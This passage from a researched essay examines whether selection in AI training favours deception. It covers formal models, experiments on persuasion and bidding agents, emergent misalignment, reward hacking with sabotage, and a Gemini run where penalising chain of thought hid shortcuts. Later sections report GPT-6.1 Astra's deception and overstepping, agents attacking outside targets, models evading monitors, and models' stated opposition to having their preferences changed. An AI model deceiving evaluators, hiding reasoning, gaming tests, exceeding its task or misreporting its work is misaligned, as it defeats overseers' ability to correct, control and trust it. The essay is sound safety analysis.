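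Domestication can also be incomplete. Dogs sometimes bite, and after thousands of years of breeding, cattle still struggle when they are in danger. Breeders had to work against instincts inherited from wild ancestors. AIs have no wild ancestors, but language models learn from the writing of people, who inherited such instincts too. Heylighen thinks models absorb mostly good values this way, but the same writing also contains a great deal of ambition and deceit.

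### A tree of self-designed programs

Harris published a mathematical model in April 2026 that includes one of the features Cowen asked for. In it, AIs design their own successors, but people decide which of them to run. The model does not include contracts.

The model starts with one program, which designs others, which design others in turn, so the possible designs form a branching tree. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing particular successors. People can't change these probabilities. They control only a program's fitness, which here means the amount of computing power they give its successors. The successors of a program with a fitness of 2 get twice as much computing power as those of a program with a fitness of 1.

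The tree never returns to an earlier design, whereas in animal evolution a later mutation can reverse an earlier one. Most animal mutations are also small, while a self-designing AI might produce a successor with almost nothing in common with itself. There are also far too many possible programs to test, since the number of programs that would fit into one terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits.

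Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If each program designs only one successor, and that successor is always slightly worse, fitness falls in every generation. Careful evaluation can't prevent this, because people never have a better program to choose.

The fittest program may not have the most successful descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line has 3 members and B's has 2. After ten generations, A's line still has 3 and B's has 1,024. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a line its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. People who fund whatever performs best today could therefore be funding a line that will soon stop growing.

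### The locking condition

Harris then proves that average fitness approaches an upper limit, f*, under two assumptions. The first is that fitness has such a limit and that the reachable programs either attain it or come arbitrarily close to it. The second is that every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies like itself.

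For example, suppose f* is 2 and η is 10%. The tree will eventually produce a program with a fitness above 1.9, and this program will produce locked copies. Their line then grows by a factor of more than 1.9 each generation.

Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 grow faster, as a group, than the rest of the population. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less can grow by a factor of at most 1.9. An unlocked program with a higher fitness sends at least 10% of its successors into the locked group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the rest. The locked group's share of the population therefore approaches 100%. The same reasoning works with 1.99 or any number just below 2, so average fitness must approach 2.

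In practice, locking could mean keeping the best designs unchanged and continuing to run them. Harris shows that average fitness could rise and fall forever if the only guarantee is that each program has a fixed chance of producing a different successor that is at least as fit.

The upper limit also matters, because without one a program might be so much fitter than everything before it that its successors make up almost the whole next generation. If 10% of them are locked copies and most of the others are useless, nearly 90% of the population will be useless, and this could happen repeatedly. Even with a limit, high average fitness doesn't rule out disaster if a single bad program can cause one.

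### Capability and deception together

Harris uses the model to examine what happens when people partly reward deception without knowing it. A program's fitness is now the sum of two contributions, one from its real capability and one from how well it misleads its evaluators. The two are independent, so any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and deceptive programs are neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Harris proves that with locking and an upper limit on fitness, both contributions approach their maximum, because total fitness can't reach its highest value if either falls short.

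Suppose capability contributes either 1 or 1.5, and deception contributes either 0 or 0.3. The four possible kinds of program have these fitnesses:

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 1 | 1.3 |
| More capable | 1.5 | 1.8 |

If all four kinds of program start out equally common and copy themselves exactly, the capable deceivers make up 83% of the population after ten generations and 97% after twenty. The capable honest programs fall to 13% and then to under 3%. People get the more capable AIs they wanted. Deception rises along with capability because people have rewarded both, although neither causes the other.

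The result depends on deception raising fitness. Suppose evaluators catch a deceptive program with probability q, and a caught program loses 1 from its fitness instead of gaining 0.3. Deception then contributes 0.3 × (1 − q) − q on average, or 0.3 − 1.3q, which is negative if q is more than about 23%. If evaluators catch 40% of deceivers, deception contributes −0.22, and the capable deceivers' fitness drops to 1.28. From equal starting numbers, the capable honest programs make up 82% of the population after ten generations and 96% after twenty. Harris's proof still applies, but honesty now contributes more to fitness than deception does.

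Catching most deceivers may not be enough if some are much better at deceiving than others. Suppose evaluators catch 40% of clumsy deceivers but only 10% of skilful ones. Skilful deception then contributes 0.17, so a capable program that uses it has a fitness of 1.67 and gradually replaces the honest ones. Even if evaluators shut down every deceiver they caught, the capable and skilful ones would have an average fitness of 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, still more than the 1.5 of a capable honest program. To reverse the direction of selection, evaluators have to ensure that every kind of deception the programs can reach lowers their fitness.

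Harris suggests allocating computing power to programs according to their results on a well-defined task, rather than by human judgement. This would remove the reward for misleading human evaluators, but programs could still gain by exploiting flaws in the task, as a coding model does when it writes code to match a faulty test. An automatic score would also miss any danger it wasn't built to measure, even one that a human evaluator might have noticed.

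The assumption of independence simplifies the proof but may be wrong. If deception used so much computing power that no deceptive program could be highly capable, the capable deceivers, with a fitness of 1.8, wouldn't exist. The capable honest programs, at 1.5, would then beat the less capable deceivers, at 1.3. Capability might instead make deception harder to detect, which would give the capable deceivers an even greater advantage.

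Harris's model also leaves out interaction between programs. They can't trade, threaten one another or form alliances, so the model can't show whether AIs would cooperate with each other or turn against people. They also can't combine code from different lines, although Boudry and Friederich consider such borrowing one of the main differences between AI development and animal evolution. In the model, people's actions don't affect how a program designs its successors.

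People don't respond to the programs either, because the rule for allocating computing power never changes. Real developers who discovered that they had been rewarding deception could change their tests. Harris's results describe what happens over an unlimited number of generations and don't show how much time developers would have to make that discovery.

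## 2025 and 2026: experiments in rewarding models for success

Harris's model assumed that deception could win a program more computing power. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether real language models become less honest when people reward them for winning customers, votes or contracts, or for passing tests. Some of these experiments found that rewarding one kind of behaviour can change how a model acts in situations unrelated to the reward.

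### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories, all from material the researchers supplied and with instructions to stay faithful to it.

El and Zou had a model write two messages for each product, candidate or story. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read both messages and picked one. El and Zou trained the writing model to imitate whichever message most characters preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the characters thought of each message.

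Training made the messages slightly more popular. A 50% win rate against the original model would mean no improvement. With text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of the time in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. Qwen's win rates, in the same order, were 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%.

El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in messages about new products, candidates and stories. These were the percentages of messages with each kind of harm before and after training with text feedback:

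| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Invented figures in speeches | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Invented figures in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation. The share of posts with invented figures rose from about 17 in 1,000 to 48. Llama's posts also became more popular, but fewer of them contained invented figures.

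Some of the study's best-known comparisons combine different experiments. The abstract sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained without text feedback and the deception figure from Llama trained with it. With Qwen, misleading claims rose from about 9 to 13 in 1,024 sales pitches. A change that small could be chance, and it can't be a trade-off for greater success, because the pitches became hardly any more popular.

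The results also depend on how harm was defined. The test for disinformation checked only whether a message contained numbers that were missing from the source. It flagged a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article gave it as at least 78. It would miss a lie without numbers and would flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere. The test for populism checked for phrases such as "fight for the people", which some candidates would willingly use.

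El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading sales claims and populist language again increased, by averages of 18% and 19%. But on average, the rate of invented figures in speeches didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%. This supports Cowen's argument that the traits people select for depend on what they want from an AI.

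These audiences saw the two messages but not the source, so they couldn't check the details, and the model wasn't penalised for inventing plausible ones. When El and Zou asked 38 people to compare product descriptions by Llama, participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had therefore predicted human tastes well, but the people couldn't check the descriptions either. El and Zou suggest that real users who know more about the subject might penalise fabrication.

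Selection among finished messages doesn't fully explain the rise in Qwen's invented figures. If 1.66% of messages contain an invented figure, at most 3.32% of pairs do. So even if the audience always preferred the message with an invented figure, at most 3.32% of Qwen's training examples would have contained one. After training, 4.79% of Qwen's messages did. If Qwen invented figures about as often for the training stories as for the test stories, it must have learned something broader, perhaps a more dramatic style that made inventions more likely.

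### Competing for contracts

*Evolving Deception* tests larger models in situations that give them stronger reasons to lie. In each of 50 scenarios, two AI agents bid for a job. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for no more than $5,000, which neither bidder can honestly promise. The junior developer would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the senior developer needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

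GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. It also played an auditor, who knew each bidder's real costs and abilities and counted the false claims. Six models took turns as the first bidder. After a session, the first bidder reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its instructions, but its weights didn't change. These results are from sessions in which the researchers' instructions didn't mention deception.

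| Model | Wins before | Wins after | Sessions with a false claim, before | Sessions with a false claim, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% |

The models were already making false claims in most sessions before they revised anything. The average number of false claims per session rose from 3.3 to 3.7, while the models won more than six times as often. The extra false claims seem unlikely to account for all the extra wins. The models may have learned to lie more convincingly, or just to write better proposals.

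The win rates are hard to interpret. The "before" figures match a separate test in which each bidder made a single proposal. No bidder in that test won more than 12% of the contracts, although the client was supposed to choose one of the two bidders every time. In another test, where the bidders debated each other, their win rates added up to 100% as expected. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a difference in how the researchers ran or scored the sessions.

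*Evolving Deception* calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a rare alternative can't spread. To test this, researchers would have to put a few honest bidders into a population of deceivers and follow them over many generations. In this experiment, only one bidder revised its strategy, it did so only once, and strategies did not compete to reproduce. The results support the narrower claim that models which already lie to a client who can't check will keep lying after a chance to reconsider.

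The researchers also tried to steer the revisions of three models in 10 scenarios. They told some agents to win at all costs, and others that lying would ruin their reputation. Gemini won every contract after being advised to be honest, but still made false claims in about 40% of its turns. The agents' original instructions also allowed deception, so the experiment doesn't show how well a fully honest bidder would do.

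The researchers then tried the revised strategies in nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every contract with the strategies developed under the advice to win at all costs. Qwen's supposedly honest strategy won 67%, or about six of the nine. *Evolving Deception* takes this as evidence that deception transfers to new situations better than honesty, but nine scenarios is a small sample, and they all came from the same set. Bidders also had no reputation to protect, despite the warning about it, because the client judged each contract only by what they said and had no record of their past behaviour.

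Experiments in which agents interact repeatedly have been more encouraging. El and Zou mention research, including Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural evolution of cooperation among LLM agents* (2024), in which such interactions between language models can lead to cooperation and social norms. This is consistent with the bidding results, because a client with no memory can't respond to earlier behaviour the way players in Axelrod's tournaments could.

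### How bad behaviour spreads

A model that learns to invent figures because readers like them has learned something close to what the training rewarded. Other experiments have had much wider effects. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of unsafe examples, such as code with security flaws, and the models began to behave harmfully or deceptively in other areas too.

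In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) reproduced the effect in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They trained some copies on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions and others on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. They then tested the models with 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice, and scored the worst of ten replies to each from 0 (harmless) to 1 (overtly harmful).

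The original models averaged 0.07. Training on insecure code raised the average to 0.39, and training on wrong trivia answers raised it to 0.71. These scores use only the worst of ten replies, so typical replies were probably less harmful. The larger effect of the trivia is still striking, because a wrong quiz answer does far less damage than a security flaw.

Vaugrante and colleagues then retrained the models on secure code or correct answers. This reversed only part of the change. The averages fell to 0.24 for the code models and 0.43 for the trivia models, and among the trivia models only the largest almost recovered. When asked to choose between harmless and harmful intentions, the retrained trivia models scored only 0.09, so a developer who relied on their stated intentions would have overestimated the recovery.

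One explanation is that language models learn from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and later training makes one of them more prominent. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that other researchers have found patterns inside networks that correspond to toxic characters. Strengthening these patterns makes a model behave worse across a wide range of tasks. If the explanation is right, training on insecure code makes a model more likely to imitate a careless or malicious character, including that character's other habits.

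Suppose a model initially acts like a helpful programmer 99% of the time and a malicious one 1% of the time. The helpful programmer supplies insecure code without a warning in 1% of cases, and the malicious one in 50%. Given one piece of insecure code supplied without a warning, the probability that the malicious programmer wrote it is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. Given two pieces from the same programmer, it is about 96%. Training may have a similar effect, without literally doing this calculation, if changing the character is the easiest way for the network to match the examples.

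In those experiments, researchers supplied the bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied whether the same thing could happen when a model learned to cheat on its own. They trained a model on documents about reward hacking (earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score), then gave it tasks where such cheating worked. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the model reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work.

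The training rewarded high scores, not sabotage. Cheating was one way to get high scores, and the other misbehaviour, including the sabotage, came with the cheating. Selection for success can in this way lead to much worse behaviour than the score itself favours, but only if the model can cheat on its tasks. If the only way to get a high score is to do the work, training can improve the model's abilities without rewarding cheating.

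MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that changing the instructions could reduce the spread. Wichers and colleagues (2025) call the general method "inoculation prompting". The instructions tell the model to misbehave during training, and it then misbehaves less once those instructions are removed. A coding model might learn to exploit a faulty test with or without such instructions, but with them it is doing what it was asked to do.

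The example of the two programmers suggests why this could work. If a teacher asks for insecure code to use in a lesson, the helpful programmer might supply it as often as the malicious one. If so, the code doesn't help identify who wrote it, and the probability that the programmer is malicious stays at 1%. A model can therefore get the same training score but learn something quite different. Inoculation limits the damage from cheating during training, but developers still have to repair the tests if they want a model that solves the tasks.

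### Whether good behaviour spreads too

At OpenAI, Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether rewarding good behaviour has equally broad effects. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks, and generated conversations in 12 fields to test them. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter for important visitors arriving in 50 minutes. A good answer does not put the whole fleet through a risky software update just to make the robots look better.

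These conversations made up 5% of one model's training data, and ordinary tasks made up the rest. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computing power on ordinary tasks alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of honesty, safety and helpfulness in areas such as health. Its average advantage across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

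Another experiment limited the special conversations to health. The resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Some of these tests used unsolvable coding problems, which a model can pass only by cheating. The score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large improvement, though the model still cheated often.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, while the model rewarded for the good traits improved significantly on seven. The content of the conversations was therefore not enough to produce the gains. The experiment also suggests that making a model more helpful doesn't automatically make it more honest or careful.

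The model behaved well without losing ability. Its score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 71.5% to 76.2%, and its score on a software engineering test rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) that deception can't be removed from advanced AI without damaging its intelligence. They show that a model can become more honest and more capable at the same time, though not that all deception can be removed.

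Some of the improvement may have other explanations. The model refused more requests, 23.9% compared with 13.2% on the safety tests and 2.7% compared with 1.5% in everyday conversations. However, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only the cases in which neither model refused. The model might also have become better at recognising when it was being tested. They checked this with 16 tests based on real users' conversations and found improvements on 14, but the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, so they couldn't rule out that recognising tests had played some part.

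They also tried to undo the good behaviour by training the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model hadn't gone through the reward-based training stage. Any long training of that kind might have made a model's behaviour harder to change, so this result doesn't show that the good traits were responsible for the smaller drop.

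Training a model on documents about good behaviour seems to have less effect than rewarding it for behaving well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

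The documents made the expected difference on multiple-choice questions about similar situations. But in more realistic conversations, the two models given the documents usually behaved about equally well, and on one test the model given documents about badly behaved AIs did better. When the models carried out tasks as agents, all three had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that documents about either kind of AI may make a model more alert to safety.

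This result is a problem for Heylighen's hope that models absorb good values from human writing and keep them. It shows that a lesson a model has learned from text can fail to affect its actions, even when the model can still answer a question about it correctly. The experiment used only one kind of model, and the documents covered a narrow range of invented situations, so it doesn't show that human writing in general has no lasting influence.

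### A penalty on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result. A coding model might write that it can't solve a problem and will instead change the test so that it always passes. If developers penalise such plans, the model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating without writing about it.

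Google discovered which of these had happened in one case after a mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run, which was small and not part of any released model.

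Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, as measured by how often words associated with reward hacking appeared. But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A developer who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a slight fall in shortcuts when the total had risen.

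In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in shortcuts, because the tasks may have rewarded them anyway.

The penalty selected against writing about shortcuts. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns an average of 0.6, because it sometimes fails. If the developer subtracts 2 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, a mentioned shortcut earns −1 and an unmentioned one still earns 1. An honest attempt then scores better than a mentioned shortcut but worse than an unmentioned one, so training favours unmentioned shortcuts. The model only has to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning some of the time, without any plan to deceive its developers,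 for training to strengthen whatever led to the better score.

Now suppose the developer ignores the reasoning and uses a hidden test that catches half of all shortcuts, whether or not the model mentions them. With the same penalty of 2 points, a shortcut earns 0 on average. The honest attempt, at 0.6, is now the best choice, and the model gains nothing by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning. As with the evaluators in Harris's model, the test has to catch enough cases, here more than one shortcut in five.

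Chen and colleagues argue that attempts to prevent deception select for more covert deception. Google's result is a clear example, but the hidden test shows that not every penalty has this effect. A penalty encourages concealment when hiding the behaviour is easier than giving it up. Google cites the accident to explain why it does not normally penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Other companies have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of written reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) to the reward calculation during the training of three Claude models, and that Anthropic took a long time to notice. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a similar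 problem at OpenAI, where the models that graded some training runs could read the reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made its models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

OpenAI's experience doesn't necessarily conflict with Google's. Letting a grader read a model's reasoning changes what training selects only if the reasoning affects the score. A grader that scores mainly the final answer would put little pressure on a model to hide anything, but one that penalises every mention of a shortcut would favour models that leave such mentions out.

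## 2025 and 2026: whether more capable models have behaved better

Most experiments on rewards change only one part of a model's training. But commercial models go through many kinds of training, some rewarding success and others rewarding honesty or caution, so the overall effect on their behaviour could be good or bad. Tests and incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how these models have behaved, although many of the figures come from companies testing their own models.

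### Signs of improvement

In March 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, judged that models had become more aligned with their developers' intentions as they became more capable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that alignment has improved by several measures, including how well models follow their developers' written rules. The graphs are "fake" because they sketch Barak's intuitions and don't plot data.

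Barak didn't think the improvement was fast enough. Models still exploited flaws in their tests, gave in to users who tried to trick them, and were sometimes dishonest, while people were trusting them with more important work. If a model goes wrong half as often but does five times as many tasks, it will produce two and a half times as many failures, and each may do more damage.

Barak thought the best news was that researchers had not seen very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use some models to monitor others. But Barak warned that if models began to scheme, it would be hard even to measure how aligned they were.

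Developers' own tests have since shown some large improvements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. In tests of office work, it was also less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. OpenAI attributes the progress to changes throughout training, from how it chooses the initial text to how it grades tasks later on.

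Anthropic reported a similar improvement between two versions of its Claude Mythos model. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulation runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Anthropic cautioned that the test doesn't predict behaviour in the real world. A 30% rate of severely harmful actions is still very high, even in a simulation.

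### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not follow this pattern. The company had planned to launch it in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

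Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company shelved the model. It showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of staying within its authorised tasks and of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

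Overstepping a task and failing to report it are worse together than either fault alone. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a folder, and it also deletes old files from a colleague's folder. The colleague can restore the files if the agent reports the deletion, but won't know they are missing if it reports only the tidying.

Behaviour improved on most of OpenAI's tests from Sol to GPT-6 Astra, then got worse on at least two of them from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra. Each new model was meant to be more capable than the last. Two comparisons are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a developer's more capable model can behave better or worse than its predecessor.

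### Whether the agents were doing their jobs

In 2026, several AI agents acted against people or companies outside the tests they were taking. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in a test of hacking ability "took sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task". AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and the agents misused it in a small number of runs.

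Such an attack shows that an agent can do harm and that it didn't stay within its limits. The reason for the attack determines what we can infer about the agent's goals. An agent in a hacking test might break into an outside company because the answers are stored there. The break-in would then be an instrumental goal, and the agent would have no reason to attack if it could pass the test without doing so. Another agent might break in to get computing power for a purpose of its own, and it would have a reason to continue even after passing the test.

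Both agents are dangerous. The first treats other people's computers as something to use, which is how Bostrom's pi calculator treats everything. But developers could greatly reduce the danger from the first agent by closing off the test environment and penalising shortcuts, whereas the second has a final goal that nobody gave it.

Models' own accounts of cheating fit the first kind of agent better. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat in tests, the models didn't consistently admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Models that acknowledged the action often said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. Jain's description of GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that kept going without checking back also suggests that it was too persistent at its assigned task. This isn't strong evidence, because a model hiding a goal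 could give the same answers.

The incidents also don't show that goals get worse as models become more capable. A weak model that tries to attack a company will fail, perhaps unnoticed. A weak and a strong model may differ only in what they can get away with, like the two chess robots that had the same goal but treated their off switches differently. Poor security can contribute to incidents too. eWeek reports that Anthropic blamed both security controls and model behaviour for the AISI episode, in which a person rejected the agent's code and investigators found no real-world harm.

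### Harder to monitor

Developers rely on monitors, often other language models, that read an agent's actions and its written reasoning. A model can defeat a monitor that reads its reasoning by working out the important steps without writing them down, or by controlling what it writes.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' poor control over their written reasoning as a safeguard. By September the safeguard was weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, which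 suggests that Astra can mainly hide plans that need little reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more problems without writing out the steps. Later training with rewards, and training on text from other models, can give a model more control over its reasoning. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. The ability to solve problems without writing out the steps seems to come directly from getting better at predicting text, so developers can't avoid it just by choosing better rewards.

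AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that when testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed-off computer environments), recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Monitoring a model's actions therefore can't yet fully replace reading its reasoning.

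These tests measure whether models can evade a monitor when told to, not whether they would choose to. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. However, weaker monitoring makes good results less convincing. Suppose Sol misbehaved seriously 100 times and a monitor flagged 80. Astra would get half as many flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor was just as good, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40. Detection probably didn't fall that far, since OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes mainly from tests in which it told Astra to evade. But if the monitor relied on written reasoning, some of the drop in flags may be due to weaker detection.

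### What larger models prefer

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and had them choose one from each pair. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

They then looked for a utility function that would explain each model's choices. They gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is then

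P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution. If the utilities differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

More capable models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle of preferences, like the one that could keep Omohundro's driver circling between three cities. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. When the largest models gave free-form answers to questions such as which one painting they would save from a museum fire, they chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

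These coherent preferences were a mix of good and bad. Larger models more strongly disliked gaining power by coercion, although some capable models were exceptions. Their liking for other kinds of power was moderate and didn't change with size. Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences reversed in future, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. That isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a model that prefers fewer deaths from malaria ought to dislike the idea of coming to prefer more. Mazeika and colleagues note that this opposition doesn't mean today's models actively resist being changed.

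The results that attracted the most concern were "exchange rates" between lives. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value 10 American lives about as much as one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these rates by assuming that N lives in a given country have a utility of a ln N + b, where a and b depend on the country. Going from 1 life to 10 therefore adds only 2.3a. Suppose two countries have the same a, and their values of b differ by 0.46. If a is 0.4, one life in the favoured country is worth about 3 in the other. If a is 0.2, it is worth about 10. A small bias between countries can therefore produce a shocking exchange rate when a model's utility rises little with the number of lives.

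A model's stated preferences also may not affect what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and again found coherent preferences, which predicted 94% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for an imaginary competition. If a text won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the texts written for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

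The models could have done better work, because when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. But when winning would fund something generally considered harmful, the texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no particular outcome. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. Training against harm therefore seems to have affected the models' work, while their own rankings of countries, religions, animals and policies didn't.

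Later studies also cast doubt on whether each model has a single, stable set of values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model ranks countries differently when people use it in different settings. Mazeika and colleagues had found that models' preferences grow more alike as the models get larger, perhaps because they learn from much the same text. But *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that models still differ when they act as agents.

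### Consistent errors and random ones

More coherent preferences might lead people to expect that capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when it has no consistent mistake.

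Suppose a workshop needs 10 sheets of steel a week. A small planning model orders 12 sheets half the time and 14 the other half. A larger model orders 10 half the time and 12 the other half.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Average order | 13 | 11 |
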